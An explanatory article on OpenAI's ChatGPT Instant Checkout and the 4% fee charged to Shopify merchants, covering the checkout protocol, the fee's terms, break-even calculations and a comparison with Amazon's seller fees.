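# OpenAI's 4% fee on Shopify merchants' sales through ChatGPT checkout

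## What was Instant Checkout, and how did a sale in ChatGPT work?

Instant Checkout was a feature of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, that let shoppers in the United States buy a product without leaving the conversation. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2025 and withdrew it in March 2026, saying that the first version had lacked flexibility. Shoppers paid nothing extra. OpenAI planned to make money by charging merchants a fee on each completed sale. The fee for merchants on Shopify, a Canadian e-commerce company, was 4% of the sale, which became known in January 2026.

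### Shopify, and shopping in ChatGPT before the launch

Shopify sells software that merchants use to run their own online stores. In Shopify's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025, "our merchants" means shops that pay for a subscription to the platform. Steve Madden, a Shopify customer, sells shoes on its own site and has to attract shoppers there itself. Amazon, by contrast, draws shoppers to its marketplace, where outside sellers list their goods. When one of those sellers makes a sale, Amazon keeps a percentage of the price, called the referral fee. Sellers may also owe a platform other charges. A platform's take rate is the total of all the fees it collects on a sale, as a share of the sale's value, so $12 in fees on a $100 order is a take rate of 12%.

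The usual measure of a sales channel's size is gross merchandise value (GMV), the total value of the goods sold through it before fees. Shopify calls it gross merchandise volume, subtracts refunds, and includes shipping, duties and value-added tax. By that count, its merchants sold $378.44 billion in 2025, according to Vimal (2026), in *Shopify posts 30% revenue growth and launches $2bn buyback*. Shopify's own revenue that year, including subscriptions, was $11.55 billion, or about 3% of GMV. A 4% fee would therefore give OpenAI a larger share of a sale than Shopify earns on average.

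ChatGPT helped people shop for some months before it could sell them anything. On 28 April 2025 OpenAI added product results to ChatGPT's search, with pictures, prices, reviews and links to pages where shoppers could buy. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI adds shopping features to ChatGPT Search* reported that the first categories were fashion, beauty, home goods and electronics. PPC Land put ChatGPT's search traffic at a billion searches a week. TechSpot quoted Adam Fry, the product lead for ChatGPT search, as saying of the results, "They are not sponsored." Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out ‘instant’ purchases directly from ChatGPT*, compared the arrangement to a Google search because shoppers still had to finish the purchase on the merchant's website. Unlike Google, which earns most of its money from sending people to other companies' sites, OpenAI took no commission or other payment for doing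 so.

### The launch, and a fee without a figure

OpenAI announced Instant Checkout in *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), where it said more than 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. The feature opened to US users on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, but at first they could buy only one item at a time, and only from US sellers on Etsy, the marketplace for handmade and vintage goods. OpenAI planned to add multi-item carts, more merchants and more countries, and it listed over a million Shopify merchants, including Glossier, SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori, as "coming soon". Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, promised a rollout "very very soon" in a post that Shopify (2025) reproduced in its launch statement. Etsy's shares rose 16% on the day of the announcement and Shopify's rose more than 6%, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds Instant Checkout shopping feature to ChatGPT* (2025).

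Two weeks later, Walmart (2025) announced that its customers would "soon" be able to buy through Instant Checkout. According to Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart Becomes Latest Retailer to Join ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2025), this would start later that fall and include Sam's Club, Walmart's membership chain. Much of Instant Checkout in these months had been announced but not yet launched. On 24 November, in time for holiday shopping, OpenAI released a tool that compiles buyer's guides, but it still sent buyers to the retailers' own sites. Buying from the guides through Instant Checkout would come "in the future", according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025).

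OpenAI disclosed little about money. Merchants would pay "a small fee on completed purchases", which would not change the shopper's price or, OpenAI said, the product results. Jackson (2025), in *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT*, found on OpenAI's page for merchants that OpenAI would refund the fee if the shopper returned the product, and that it justified the fee by saying Instant Checkout "makes conversion faster and more likely". The conversion rate is the share of shoppers or visits that end in a purchase. If 1,000 people look at a pair of shoes and 20 buy them, the rate is 2%. Online retailers commonly reason that every extra page, login and card form gives shoppers another chance to give up. At launch, OpenAI's case for the fee depended on shoppers buying more often inside ChatGPT than they would after clicking a link, but the announcement contained no numbers on that.

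OpenAI also did not say how large the fee was. Shopifreaks' *Everything We Know About OpenAI’s launch of Instant Checkout in ChatGPT* (2025) said the fee might vary by partner and reported that Etsy's sellers would owe none for the time being. Shopify promised its merchants "transparent fees" but gave no figure either. Search Engine Land's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT brings agentic commerce to life* listed other missing details, including how Shopify merchants would turn the feature on and how orders of several items would work.

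### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a shopper types "best running shoes under $100", one of OpenAI's own examples. ChatGPT answers with a set of product cards. For participating merchants, the prices and stock levels come from a product feed, a structured file that the merchant sends to OpenAI and refreshes daily. At this point the shopper has not bought anything, and the merchant does not know about the shopper.

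Some of the cards carry a "Buy" button, though many did not in the first week. Modern Retail's *How Etsy sellers feel about the new ChatGPT checkout integration* (2025) describes a test with requests such as "Buy Etsy dog mug". Each request returned dozens of Etsy products, but many had only a "visit" button that led to Etsy's website. An Etsy spokesperson explained that Instant Checkout covered millions of items, but only from sellers in Offsite Ads, Etsy's program for advertising sellers' goods around the web.

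When the shopper taps "Buy", ChatGPT has to get the cost of the order from the merchant's systems, because only they can calculate it. They communicate through the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard that OpenAI built with the payments company Stripe for exchanging product, order and payment data. ChatGPT opens a checkout session on the merchant's server, specifying the item and quantity. Once the shopper has given an address, the server sends back the tax, shipping options and total. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Agentic Commerce*, gives an example in which a $3.00 item, $0.30 in tax and $1.00 for standard shipping come to $4.30. If the shopper switches to express shipping at $5.00, the server returns a new total of $8.30. ChatGPT shows the merchant's figures on the checkout screen, and the shopper has not yet paid at this stage.

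To pay, ChatGPT subscribers could use the card on file for their subscription. Others could enter a card or use an express option such as Link, Stripe's service for saved payment details. OpenAI then sent a one-time payment request, with a maximum amount and an expiry time, to the merchant's payment provider, the company that processes the merchant's card payments. OpenAI did not charge the card itself. The provider returned a token, a string of characters that stood in for the card. Stripe tied its version to one merchant and one cart total, so a thief could not spend it at another shop. ChatGPT passed the token to the merchant. At this point the shopper had authorized a payment, but the money was still in their account.

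The merchant's systems then check stock and signs of fraud, and accept or decline the order. If they accept, the merchant charges the shopper through its usual payment provider, as it would for a sale on its own website, and ChatGPT shows the confirmation. The money goes from the shopper's card through the provider to the merchant, and OpenAI never holds it. The merchant's name appears on the card statement. Link's *Instant Checkout in ChatGPT* explains that, for people who paid with Link, the Link app also shows that the purchase came "via" ChatGPT.

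Under ACP, the merchant is always the seller of record, the business legally responsible for a sale, including refunds and disputes. OpenAI never is. (OpenAI and Shopify both call this the "merchant of record".) The merchant calculates the sales tax and pays it to the state, ships the goods, and deals with the customer if the shoes arrive in the wrong size. It also sends ChatGPT updates on the order so that the shopper can follow it in the chat.

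The merchant is also responsible for refunds and chargebacks. For a refund, the shopper contacts the store, the store pays the money back, and its systems notify ChatGPT. In a chargeback, the cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. OpenAI gives back its fee on returned products.

The merchant and OpenAI each held some of the customer data. The record of a finished order has to contain the buyer's name and email address, and the merchant needs a delivery address, so it learns who its customer is. OpenAI promised to share only what the order required, with the shopper's permission. It kept the rest of the conversation, including details such as the shopper's budget, the shoes they rejected, and their reason for buying. A merchant can learn some of this when people browse its own site, but not when they buy in the chat.

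Etsy buyers who came from ChatGPT checked out as guests, and had to link an Etsy account afterwards before they could leave a review, message the seller or file a support ticket. One seller told Modern Retail that the business depended heavily on reviews and that the extra steps were a worry. Another, Bernice Ma, who makes wax seals in Canada, pointed out that her "about" page and social media links did not appear in ChatGPT's results. Both complaints concern the "full control" of customer relationships that OpenAI had advertised to merchants. However, the article drew on a handful of interviews from the first week, and two other sellers liked the prospect of new customers.

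### Agentic Storefronts

A merchant that wanted to join on its own had to supply the product feed, program its server to open, update and complete checkout sessions, accept the payment tokens, and pass a series of tests before going live. OpenAI said that merchants already using Stripe could enable the payment part with as little as one line of code. The rest of the work was a real obstacle for a small shop, and Shopify removed it.

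On 10 December 2025 Shopify (2025) announced Agentic Storefronts, a program that puts merchants' products into AI chatbots and records the resulting orders in their Shopify accounts. It began with ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Merchants set it up once and can switch each chatbot on or off separately. Shopify Catalog, the company's database of its merchants' products, then supplies prices, stock and product details to the chatbots they have switched on. Each order carries a label showing which chatbot it came from. Merchants could also choose whether shoppers paid in the chat or in the merchant's own online store, and they remained the seller of record either way.

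A month later, on 11 January 2026, Shopify added a new in-chat checkout in Copilot and announced that sales in Google's Gemini app and in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search, would start soon (*The agentic commerce platform*, 2026). It also opened Shopify Catalog to brands whose online stores run on other software, and introduced a second open standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol. Shopify developed this protocol with Google, and it covers much the same functions as ACP. It lets shoppers enter a discount code or loyalty details in the chat, choose how often to pay for a subscription, or pick a delivery date for a sofa.

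Merchants could now see ChatGPT, Google and Microsoft side by side on one screen, compare how many orders each channel brought in, and turn off any that wasn't worth its fee. To judge that, they needed to know what each channel charged, but OpenAI still hadn't published its fee when Shopify told merchants that their products would go on sale in the chatbots on Monday 26 January. The Keyword took that date from a report by the technology news site The Information, which also gave OpenAI's fee as 4%.

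The events up to that report, in order:

- **28 April 2025:** OpenAI adds product results to ChatGPT's search, with links to sellers' sites and no commission.
- **29 September 2025:** OpenAI launches Instant Checkout with US Etsy sellers and promises Shopify merchants soon.
- **14 October 2025:** Walmart announces that it will join.
- **24 November 2025:** OpenAI launches shopping research, which still sends buyers to retailers' sites.
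- **10 December 2025:** Shopify announces Agentic Storefronts.
- **11 January 2026:** Shopify adds Copilot's new checkout to the program and announces sales through Google.

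## What did the 4% fee cover, and what would a sale have cost the merchant?

Merchants would have paid the 4% fee on top of the usual cost of accepting a card, for a total of $7.20 in fees on a $100 order. Whether that was a good deal depended mostly on how many of the shoppers who bought through ChatGPT would have bought from the merchant anyway, which sales reports don't show.

### How the fee became known

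A Shopify spokesperson was the source for the 4% figure in The Information's report of 21 January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Merchants to Pay 4% Fee on ChatGPT Checkout Sales*. OpenAI had not confirmed the figure two days later, when InternetRetailing's *Shopify merchants face 4% OpenAI fee on ChatGPT sales, reports The Information* (2026) collected reactions from LinkedIn. Some people called the fee "steep", while others thought merchants should compare it with what they already spent on advertising to win a customer. OpenAI later confirmed the rate to a research firm, according to Forrester's *Manage The Emerging Costs Of Agentic Commerce*.

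The rollout was more gradual than the planned start date of 26 January suggests. On 8 January The Information reported that problems with product data were delaying in-app checkout for most shops. *ChatGPT Shopify Sales*, an article by AI CERTs, which sells professional certificates, put the opening after 30 January. In its guide *Agentic Commerce on Shopify*, the e-commerce agency CQL told merchants who could not find the ChatGPT setting in their accounts that Shopify was still rolling it out. In March Modern Retail (2026), drawing on details from Shopify, called the whole arrangement a pilot. The 4% fee therefore never applied to anywhere near the million merchants OpenAI had promised.

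As far as anyone knew, the 4% fee also applied only to Shopify merchants. Forrester listed the rate for other merchants among the questions OpenAI had left open.

### Who charged it, and who collected it

News reports described the fee as OpenAI's. Lagonsin (2026), in *OpenAI to charge 4% fee on Shopify ChatGPT checkout*, wrote that OpenAI deducted it at the point of transaction. But Shopify's contract with its merchants, the *Agentic Storefronts Supplemental Terms of Service* (2026), allows Shopify to "assess a fee" on orders from certain chatbots. The payment processor collects these "Agentic Storefronts Fees" on Shopify's behalf. The rate for each chatbot is listed in the merchant's Shopify account rather than in the contract, so Shopify could change a rate without amending the contract.

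That text dates from 6 October 2026, and Shopify used the same wording in the 25 May version. Both versions are later than Instant Checkout, so they are indirect evidence of the January terms. Some version of the contract was in force by then, since AI CERTs and CQL both told merchants they had to accept it before selling through ChatGPT. It would also be odd for Shopify to write a fee clause only after the one known fee had ended.

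The two accounts are consistent if Shopify billed the merchant and passed the 4% fee on to OpenAI. On a $100 order, Shopify Payments, Shopify's card-processing service, would deduct its $3.20 processing fee and $4.00 for OpenAI, leaving the merchant $92.80. How the two companies handled payments between themselves is not public.

Billing through Shopify would have spared OpenAI from invoicing each shop. It may also explain why merchants had to use Shopify Payments, a condition that Forrester, CQL and AI CERTs all report, since Shopify can deduct a fee only from a payout it handles. AI CERTs gave a more technical reason, that ACP relied on integrated payouts, but OpenAI had designed ACP to work with the payment provider a merchant already used.

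### The conditions

Merchants had to opt in to selling through ChatGPT because Shopify asked for consent wherever a chatbot charged a fee. It made products available by default in chatbots that charged nothing extra, which at that point were Google's and Microsoft's. Sagan (2026), in *Shopify merchants face 4% fee on ChatGPT-powered checkouts*, attributes this rule to Shopify's statement to The Information. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT to charge 4% fee for sales* notes the likely effect, which is that a merchant who did nothing could make sales through the free chatbots but not through ChatGPT.

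A merchant who declined ChatGPT checkout would still appear in ChatGPT's answers, with a link to its own store, according to Shopifreaks' *Shopify confirms a 4% fee on sales made through ChatGPT* (2026). Sales through that link carried no fee. To be left out of the answers, the merchant had to contact OpenAI or block web crawlers from its site.

According to CQL, the store also had to be in the United States and sell to customers there, have products that qualified for Shopify Catalog, and publish policies such as terms of service. It could not require shoppers to log in before paying, because buyers in ChatGPT had no way to do so.

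New sellers got a free trial. Shopify's contract allows for a "Promotional Period" in which Shopify waives or discounts the fee, with the length given on the merchant's account page. CQL and AI CERTs both say the trial lasted 30 days. AI CERTs adds that it began with the store's first qualifying order, and that ChatGPT checkout would switch off automatically if the merchant did not agree to continue. Under the contract, a merchant who turned the channel off after the trial and later came back would not get a second trial.

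If AI CERTs described the 30-day trial correctly, very few merchants can have paid OpenAI anything, because the feature was removed so soon. OpenAI ended Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. A store that took its first ChatGPT order on 26 January would have finished its trial on 24 February and owed the fee for about a week. A store whose first order came after the start of February would never have paid it.

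Only AI CERTs reports two further conditions: the 4% applied to the whole amount the shopper paid, including shipping and tax, and merchants did not get the fee back after a chargeback. The article says it draws on Shopify's documentation, but it is careless elsewhere. For example, it says Shopify's president reported an elevenfold rise in AI traffic, then gives the rise as sevenfold a few paragraphs later. The shipping and tax rule is plausible because card processors also charge on the full amount, and Shopify's contract does not specify what amount the fee applies to. The chargeback rule has better support. Under the contract, merchants get the fee back when an order "is cancelled or refunded", and Shopify may charge it on all other orders, with no exception for disputed payments.

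When an order is refunded, Shopify returns the chatbot fee but keeps the processing fee, so a returned $100 order would still have cost the merchant $3.20, plus any shipping costs. Shopifreaks raised the possibility that shoppers who leave their research to ChatGPT would return more items. In a survey for Adobe, 68% of people who had used AI for a purchase said that it made a return less likely. The survey measured shoppers' expectations of themselves, and Adobe did not compare their actual returns with those of other shoppers.

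### What three orders would have cost

The usual rate on Shopify Payments is 2.9% of the order plus $0.30, though it varies with the merchant's Shopify plan. Adding the 4% fee gives the following costs. The calculation for the third order assumes that AI CERTs was right about shipping and tax.

| Order | 4% fee | Payment processing | Total | Share of the goods' price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 of goods | $4.00 | $3.20 | $7.20 | 7.2% |
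| $15 of goods | $0.60 | $0.74 | $1.34 | 8.9% |
| $100 of goods, $8 shipping, $8 tax | $4.64 | $3.66 | $8.30 | 8.3% |

The small order costs proportionally more because of the fixed $0.30, which is 2% of $15 but 0.3% of $100. This supports a complaint The Keyword reported from merchants, who thought the fee manageable on expensive goods but feared it would make cheap ones hardly worth selling. In the third order, the 4% on shipping and tax adds $0.64. The merchant keeps none of the tax and usually spends the shipping money on shipping, so this charge comes out of its profit on the goods.

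Published totals differ from these because they count different fees. Marketplace Pulse's *ChatGPT's 4% Fee Confirms Marketplace Economics* put the cost of $1 million in sales at about $69,000, which leaves out the $0.30 per order. At the $70 average order that Marketplace Pulse assumed, $1 million is roughly 14,300 orders, so the fixed charges add another $4,300. AI CERTs arrived at $9.20 on a $100 order by including a 2% Shopify platform fee. As Shopifreaks explained, Shopify charges that fee to merchants who use an outside payment processor, and those merchants could not sell through Instant Checkout.

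The cost could still be higher. Chris Jones, managing director of the payments consultancy PSE Consulting, told Constantinescu (2026) that processing on Shopify can cost 3% to 5% once premium and foreign cards are included. With OpenAI's 4% fee, the total would be 7% to 9%.

In *Shopify merchants have to pay an additional 4% fee*, Choudhary quoted Jones defending the fee as "broadly in line" with what small American merchants pay for card processing. The comparison is accurate, but the merchant had to pay both fees. On the $100 order, they came to $7.20 for a sale through ChatGPT, compared with $3.20 for a sale on the merchant's own site.

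Forrester advised merchants to build the cost into their prices or keep low-markup products out of the chatbots. A merchant would have had to charge $104.30 for a $100 product to make as much as it would without the fee. Shoppers who followed the link to the merchant's own store might then find the product cheaper there. The merchant could avoid this by raising the price in both places, but would risk losing sales that had nothing to do with ChatGPT.

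### When would the fee have paid for itself?

Suppose a store takes 100 orders of $70 each through ChatGPT and makes a 30% margin, or $21 an order, before payment costs. Payment processing costs $2.33 an order, which leaves $18.67. The 4% fee is another $2.80 an order, or $280 for all 100.

If every one of those shoppers would otherwise have bought on the store's own site, the store has paid $280 and gained no extra sales. If 15 of them would not have bought at all, their orders bring in 15 times $18.67, or $280, and the store breaks even. With more than 15, it comes out ahead. A store with a 10% margin keeps $4.67 an order after processing, so it breaks even only if 60 of the 100 orders are ones it would not otherwise have had.

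In general, let *m* be the margin before payment costs, *p* the processing rate and *f* the fee, each as a share of the order's value. Let *s* be the share of ChatGPT orders that would not otherwise have happened. For each dollar of ChatGPT sales, the new orders earn the merchant *s*(*m* − *p*), while the fee costs it *f* whether the order is new or not. The merchant gains when

*s*(*m* − *p*) > *f*, or equivalently *s* > *f* / (*m* − *p*).

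The $0.30 makes *p* larger on small orders: it is about 3.3% on $70 and 4.9% on $15. With *f* at 4%, the share of orders that must be new is:

| Margin before payment costs | $15 order | $70 order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 78% | 60% |
| 20% | 26% | 24% |
| 30% | 16% | 15% |
| 50% | 9% | 9% |

The share of orders that must be new for the merchant to break even depends far more on the margin than on the size of the order, except when the margin is thin. On a $70 order, a merchant with a margin below about 7.3% loses money even if every sale is new. When the margin is thin, it also matters whether the fee is charged on shipping and tax. On the order with $8 of shipping and $8 of tax, a merchant with a 10% margin on the goods needs 63% of orders to be new if the fee is charged on the goods alone, and 73% if it is charged on shipping and tax as well.

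Whether an order counts as new depends on what would have happened if the merchant had declined ChatGPT checkout. Its products would still have appeared in ChatGPT's answers with a free link to its store. So an order doesn't count as new if the shopper would have clicked through and paid on the merchant's site, even if they first heard of the store through ChatGPT. New orders come only from shoppers who would have given up somewhere between the link and the store's checkout. For the merchant with a 30% margin, the "Buy" button had to produce about 18% more orders than the link would have from the same shoppers. With a 10% margin, it had to produce two and a half times as many.

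Savings on advertising can lower the bar. Some shoppers who would have bought anyway would have come through a paid advertisement, and the merchant avoids that cost when they buy in ChatGPT instead. Let *a* be the average advertising cost of those orders, again as a share of their value. The condition becomes

*s*(*m* − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*a* > *f*.

For the $70 order at a 10% margin, suppose 30% of the orders that would have happened anyway would have come through advertisements costing 10% of the sale. Then *a* is 3%, and the share of orders that must be new for the merchant to break even falls from 60% to 27%. If *a* is above 4%, the merchant comes out ahead even without new orders, because it saves more on advertising than it pays in fees.

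The more favorable commenters on LinkedIn made this argument. It is a good reason to want ChatGPT's recommendations, but a weaker reason to pay for its checkout. The merchant also spends nothing on advertising when a shopper finds a lamp in ChatGPT and clicks the free link. The 4% fee saves advertising money only if that shopper would otherwise have left the linked page without buying and come back later through an ad.

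Repeat business could also make the fee worthwhile, since the fee would not apply to a second purchase on the merchant's own site. However, Shopify warns merchants in its contract that the chatbot's checkout might not reproduce their settings, including the checkbox for agreeing to receive marketing. Without that permission, a merchant has less chance of bringing the buyer back.

Merchants could not observe *s* directly, because Shopify's label on a ChatGPT order could not show what the buyer would have done otherwise. A merchant could have estimated it by switching the checkout on and off in alternate weeks and comparing total orders. That would have required many orders and a long trial, and the feature was gone within six weeks.

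### Were ChatGPT's shoppers worth a premium?

In ChannelX's *OpenAI’s 4% ChatGPT checkout fee signals a shift in agentic commerce* (2026), Jones made the most developed case that the fee covers access to buyers who are ready to purchase. He called it "a toll" on shoppers who have already described what they need, compared the options and chosen one in the chat before they reach the merchant. He argued that such buyers have always cost more to reach, so merchants should compare the 4% with what one is worth rather than with card fees. He supported this with figures from Adobe and Shopify.

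During the 2025 holiday season, people who arrived at a retail site from an AI tool bought 31% more often than other visitors, according to Adobe's *AI-driven traffic surges across industries with retail experiencing biggest gains*. If 20 in every 1,000 ordinary visitors buy something, about 26 in every 1,000 from AI tools do. The difference was 54% on Thanksgiving and 38% on Black Friday. AI visitors also stayed 45% longer and looked at 13% more pages. Marketing Dive reported that their visits brought in 32% more revenue per visit than others, whereas a year earlier the other visits had brought in 51% more.

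The sample covered more than a trillion visits to American retail sites, and the change from one year to the next is striking. The size of the lead is less certain. Dynamic Business reported another Adobe figure that put it at 16%.

The larger difficulty is that Adobe counted shoppers who clicked a link to a retail site, which is how its *Holiday Shopping Season Drove a Record $257.8 Billion Online* (2026) defines AI traffic. These shoppers left the chatbot and paid at the merchant's own checkout, a route that cost merchants nothing. Jones used the 31% to justify the fee, but if anything it counts against the fee, because the free link was already bringing in buyers who had made up their minds. Adobe did not test whether in-chat checkout raised orders over the link. A 31% increase would have made in-chat checkout more profitable than the link for any merchant with a margin above about 20%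 on a $70 order.

A higher conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean more sales, either. Someone who compares six coffee grinders on retailers' sites may make six visits and one purchase. If they compare them in ChatGPT and click through to one retailer, they make one visit and one purchase. The conversion rate is then six times as high, but the number of grinders sold is the same.

Adobe's sample was also not very representative of Shopify's merchants. Practical Ecommerce's *Early AI Signals from Holiday Sales* noted that the sample leaves out Amazon and most smaller sellers, while small merchants make up most of Shopify's base. The same article criticized Adobe's best-known number, a 693% rise in AI traffic over the previous holiday season, because Adobe didn't give the starting volume or AI traffic's share of total visits or revenue. Adobe described the number of users as modest.

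Shopify also reported growth without giving totals. Harley Finkelstein, the company's president, told analysts in November 2025 that AI-driven traffic to Shopify stores was "up 7x" since January and that orders attributed to AI searches were "up 11x", according to PYMNTS's *Shopify President*. If one order in 10,000 came from AI in January, an elevenfold rise would make the share about one in 900.

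Orders grew faster than traffic, so an AI visit in the autumn was probably more likely to end in a purchase than one in January, by about 57% if Shopify counted both in the same way. The figures don't show how AI visitors compared with other visitors. They also predate Instant Checkout's general opening to Shopify's merchants, so nearly all of these buyers must have come through links, which carried no fee.

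Marketplace Pulse cited Northbeam, a company that tracks traffic for online stores, whose clients got 0.15% of their visits from AI search at the end of 2025, up from 0.01%. At that rate, a store with 10,000 visits a month would get 15 from AI search. If 2.6% of those visits ended in a purchase, the store would make one such sale about every two and a half months. Had all of those sales gone through Instant Checkout at $70 each, the 4% fee would have cost the store an average of about $1.10 a month.

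## Was 4% cheap compared with Amazon's fees?

It was cheaper for most goods. A merchant selling a $100 pair of running shoes through ChatGPT would have paid $7.20 in fees, including card processing, while Amazon would have kept $15.00. But the gap was under a dollar on $100 of consumer electronics, and some low-priced goods cost less to sell on Amazon. Amazon's sellers also get more for their money, including access to hundreds of millions of regular buyers.

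### The comparisons commentators made

Max Sinclair, chief executive of Azoma.ai, told ChannelX that the fee was "a bargain, considering Amazon's 8-15% referral fees". He made the same comparison in a guest column for TechRadar Pro, *What OpenAI's 4% checkout fee means for the future of commerce*. The column probably appeared on 24 March 2026, almost three weeks after OpenAI withdrew Instant Checkout, but Sinclair still wrote as if the fee applied. Azoma, whose clients include Mars according to InternetRetailing, helps brands appear in chatbots' answers, so it benefits when brands see ChatGPT as a good place to sell.

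Marketplace Pulse, which researches online marketplaces, put the cost of selling through ChatGPT at about 7% of sales, compared with 25% to 30% on Amazon once advertising is counted. Forrester, which sells advice to retailers and their software suppliers, called 7% "about half of Amazon's cut", but warned that the two channels might attract very different shoppers. The Information said more loosely that merchants pay more on TikTok and Amazon, and Mass Market Retailers' *OpenAI introduces 4% fee on e-commerce sales* repeated the comparison.

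Chris Jones of the payments consultancy PSE Consulting preferred to compare the fee with card processing and with Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in installments. He told ChannelX that Klarna's early fees for American merchants were higher than 4%, and that Klarna justified them by promising extra sales. That comparison supports OpenAI's fee only if its checkout also produced extra sales. Jones told Constantinescu that Amazon, eBay and Etsy take closer to 10–15% of a sale because they bring in customers as well as handling payments.

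These comparisons count different costs. Sinclair compared OpenAI's 4% alone with Amazon's referral fee. Forrester added card processing to the 4%. Marketplace Pulse did the same and added advertising to Amazon's costs. As a result, their estimates of the cost of selling through ChatGPT range from half to about a quarter of the cost of selling on Amazon.

### How Amazon charges its sellers

An outside seller on Amazon has to pay for a selling plan and a referral fee. According to Amazon's *Pricing*, the Individual plan costs $0.99 per item sold and the Professional plan costs $39.99 a month, so the Professional plan is cheaper for anyone who sells more than 40 items a month. The referral fee depends on the type of product. These were some of the US rates in August 2026:

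| Category | Referral fee |
|---|---|
| Footwear, home and kitchen, toys, and many others | 15% |
| Clothing | 5% up to $15, 10% up to $20, 17% above $20 |
| Computers, consumer electronics, full-size appliances | 8% |
| Beauty and baby products | 8% up to $10, 15% above |
| Groceries | 8% up to $15, 15% above |
| Jewelry | 20% on the first $250, 5% on the rest |
| Accessories for Amazon's own devices | 45% |

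Amazon's 2025 fee schedule lists the same rates, so sellers were almost certainly paying them when the 4% fee became known in January 2026. Sinclair's range of 8% to 15% covers most products, but not clothing above $20. That exception matters because SKIMS, Spanx and Vuori, three of the four Shopify merchants OpenAI named at launch, sell clothes.

For clothing, the rate applies to the whole price, so the seller of a $20 shirt pays $2.00 and the seller of a $21 shirt pays $3.57. For jewelry, each rate applies only to the part of the price within its range. Amazon calculates the fee on the price plus any shipping and gift wrap, but not sales tax. The minimum fee in most categories is $0.30. Sellers of books, DVDs and video games pay another $1.80 per item.

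When a seller refunds an order, Amazon keeps 20% of the referral fee, up to $5.00, and gives back the rest. A returned $100 pair of shoes therefore costs the seller $3.00 in fees. The same return through ChatGPT would have cost slightly more, $3.20, because Shopify keeps its processing fee.

Many sellers also use Fulfillment by Amazon (FBA), in which Amazon stores, packs and ships their goods and handles returns. Amazon is often said to take half of its sellers' revenue, and FBA fees are the largest part of that half. The claim goes back to Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Takes a 50% Cut of Sellers' Revenue*, which examined the accounts of a sample of sellers in 2023. A typical seller paid 15% of revenue in referral fees, 20% to 35% for FBA and up to 15% for advertising.

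Amazon's own results point to a lower average. In 2025 Amazon earned $172.2 billion from commissions, fulfillment, shipping and other services for sellers. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon GMV Surpassed $800 Billion in 2025* estimates that outside sellers sold about $575 billion of goods worldwide that year. Amazon's share was therefore 30% of their sales, or 42% if sellers had also bought every ad Amazon sold. This average may be lower than the 2023 sample's because it includes sellers who don't use FBA.

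FBA doesn't belong in a comparison with the 4% fee, though, because a merchant selling through ChatGPT also had to store and ship the goods. Sellers don't have to use FBA, and Amazon says more than 60% of its active US sellers shipped at least some of their orders themselves. It also says FBA costs an average of 70% less per unit than two-day shipping from other major US carriers. If so, some sellers save money on delivery by using Amazon, and a comparison that leaves out shipping makes selling through ChatGPT look slightly cheaper than it was. Amazon raised FBA fees for 2026 by an average of $0.08 a unit, a smaller increase than other carriers had announced, according to Mehta's *Update to U.S. Referral and Fulfillment by Amazon fees for 2026* (2025).

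### Amazon's referral fee includes card processing

Sinclair's comparison makes the 4% fee look cheaper than it was. A Shopify merchant would have paid a separate card-processing fee on top of the 4%, while an Amazon seller doesn't pay separately for processing. In the Amazon fee schedule's worked example for most products, a seller on the Professional plan receives the item price plus what the buyer paid for shipping and gift wrap, minus only the referral fee. Under Amazon's published seller agreement, an Amazon subsidiary processes the payment on the seller's behalf.

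Amazon sells payment processing separately to other websites, so its price there can be used to estimate how much of the referral fee covers processing. Amazon Pay's *Customer agreement and policies* lists a price of 2.9% plus $0.30 for a domestic purchase, the same as the usual rate on Shopify Payments. That is $3.20 on a $100 order, which leaves about $11.80 of Amazon's $15.00 referral fee to compare with OpenAI's $4.00.

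On a $100 sale, a merchant would have paid $7.20 through ChatGPT and $15.00 through Amazon, including payment processing, so ChatGPT cost about half as much. Comparing only the 4% and 15% fees makes it look like about a quarter, because the 4% excludes processing.

The table below applies this to several orders. The Amazon figures are for a seller on the Professional plan, and the figures for both sides exclude monthly subscriptions and advertising. Shipping is free unless the table lists a charge. The calculation for the order with tax relies on AI CERTs' report that the 4% applied to shipping and tax.

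| Order | Amazon's rate | Fees on Amazon | Fees through ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 jacket | 17% | $17.00 | $7.20 |
| $100 running shoes | 15% | $15.00 | $7.20 |
| $500 laptop | 8% | $40.00 | $34.80 |
| $100 of consumer electronics | 8% | $8.00 | $7.20 |
| The same, plus $8 shipping and $8 tax | 8% | $8.64 | $8.30 |
| $15 bag of coffee | 8% | $1.20 | $1.34 |
| $15 T-shirt | 5% | $0.75 | $1.34 |

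In categories where Amazon charged 8%, the lowest rate Sinclair quoted, the merchant would have saved $0.80 on a $100 order by selling through ChatGPT, and only $0.34 once shipping and tax are included. It is hard to call the 4% fee a bargain in those categories.

Where Amazon charges 8%, selling through ChatGPT costs more on orders below about $27 because of the fixed $0.30 for processing. Without that charge, ChatGPT costs 6.9%, but on these smaller orders the 1.1 percentage points saved are worth less than $0.30. At least at first, merchants couldn't get around this by selling several cheap items in one order, because Instant Checkout launched with single-item purchases only.

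### How much does advertising add?

In Marketplace Pulse's example, a typical Amazon seller with $1 million in annual sales pays $150,000 in referral fees and $100,000 to $150,000 for advertising, or $250,000 to $300,000 in total. For the same sales through ChatGPT, the seller would pay $40,000 for the 4% fee and $29,000 for card processing. Marketplace Pulse left out $4,300 in fixed charges, which would bring the total to $73,300.

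The referral fee is correct for a category where Amazon charges 15%. The advertising cost is harder to estimate because people disagree about how much advertising a seller needs. Amazon lists advertising among its optional services and argues that most businesses have to advertise wherever they sell. Marketplace Pulse argued in a 2023 article that sellers effectively have to buy ads on Amazon, because ads take up most of its best screen space and shoppers are unlikely to find a seller who doesn't buy any. But the article also reported that many resellers, who sell other companies' brands, spent less than 5% of their sales on ads, while sellers with their own brands often spent more than 10%.

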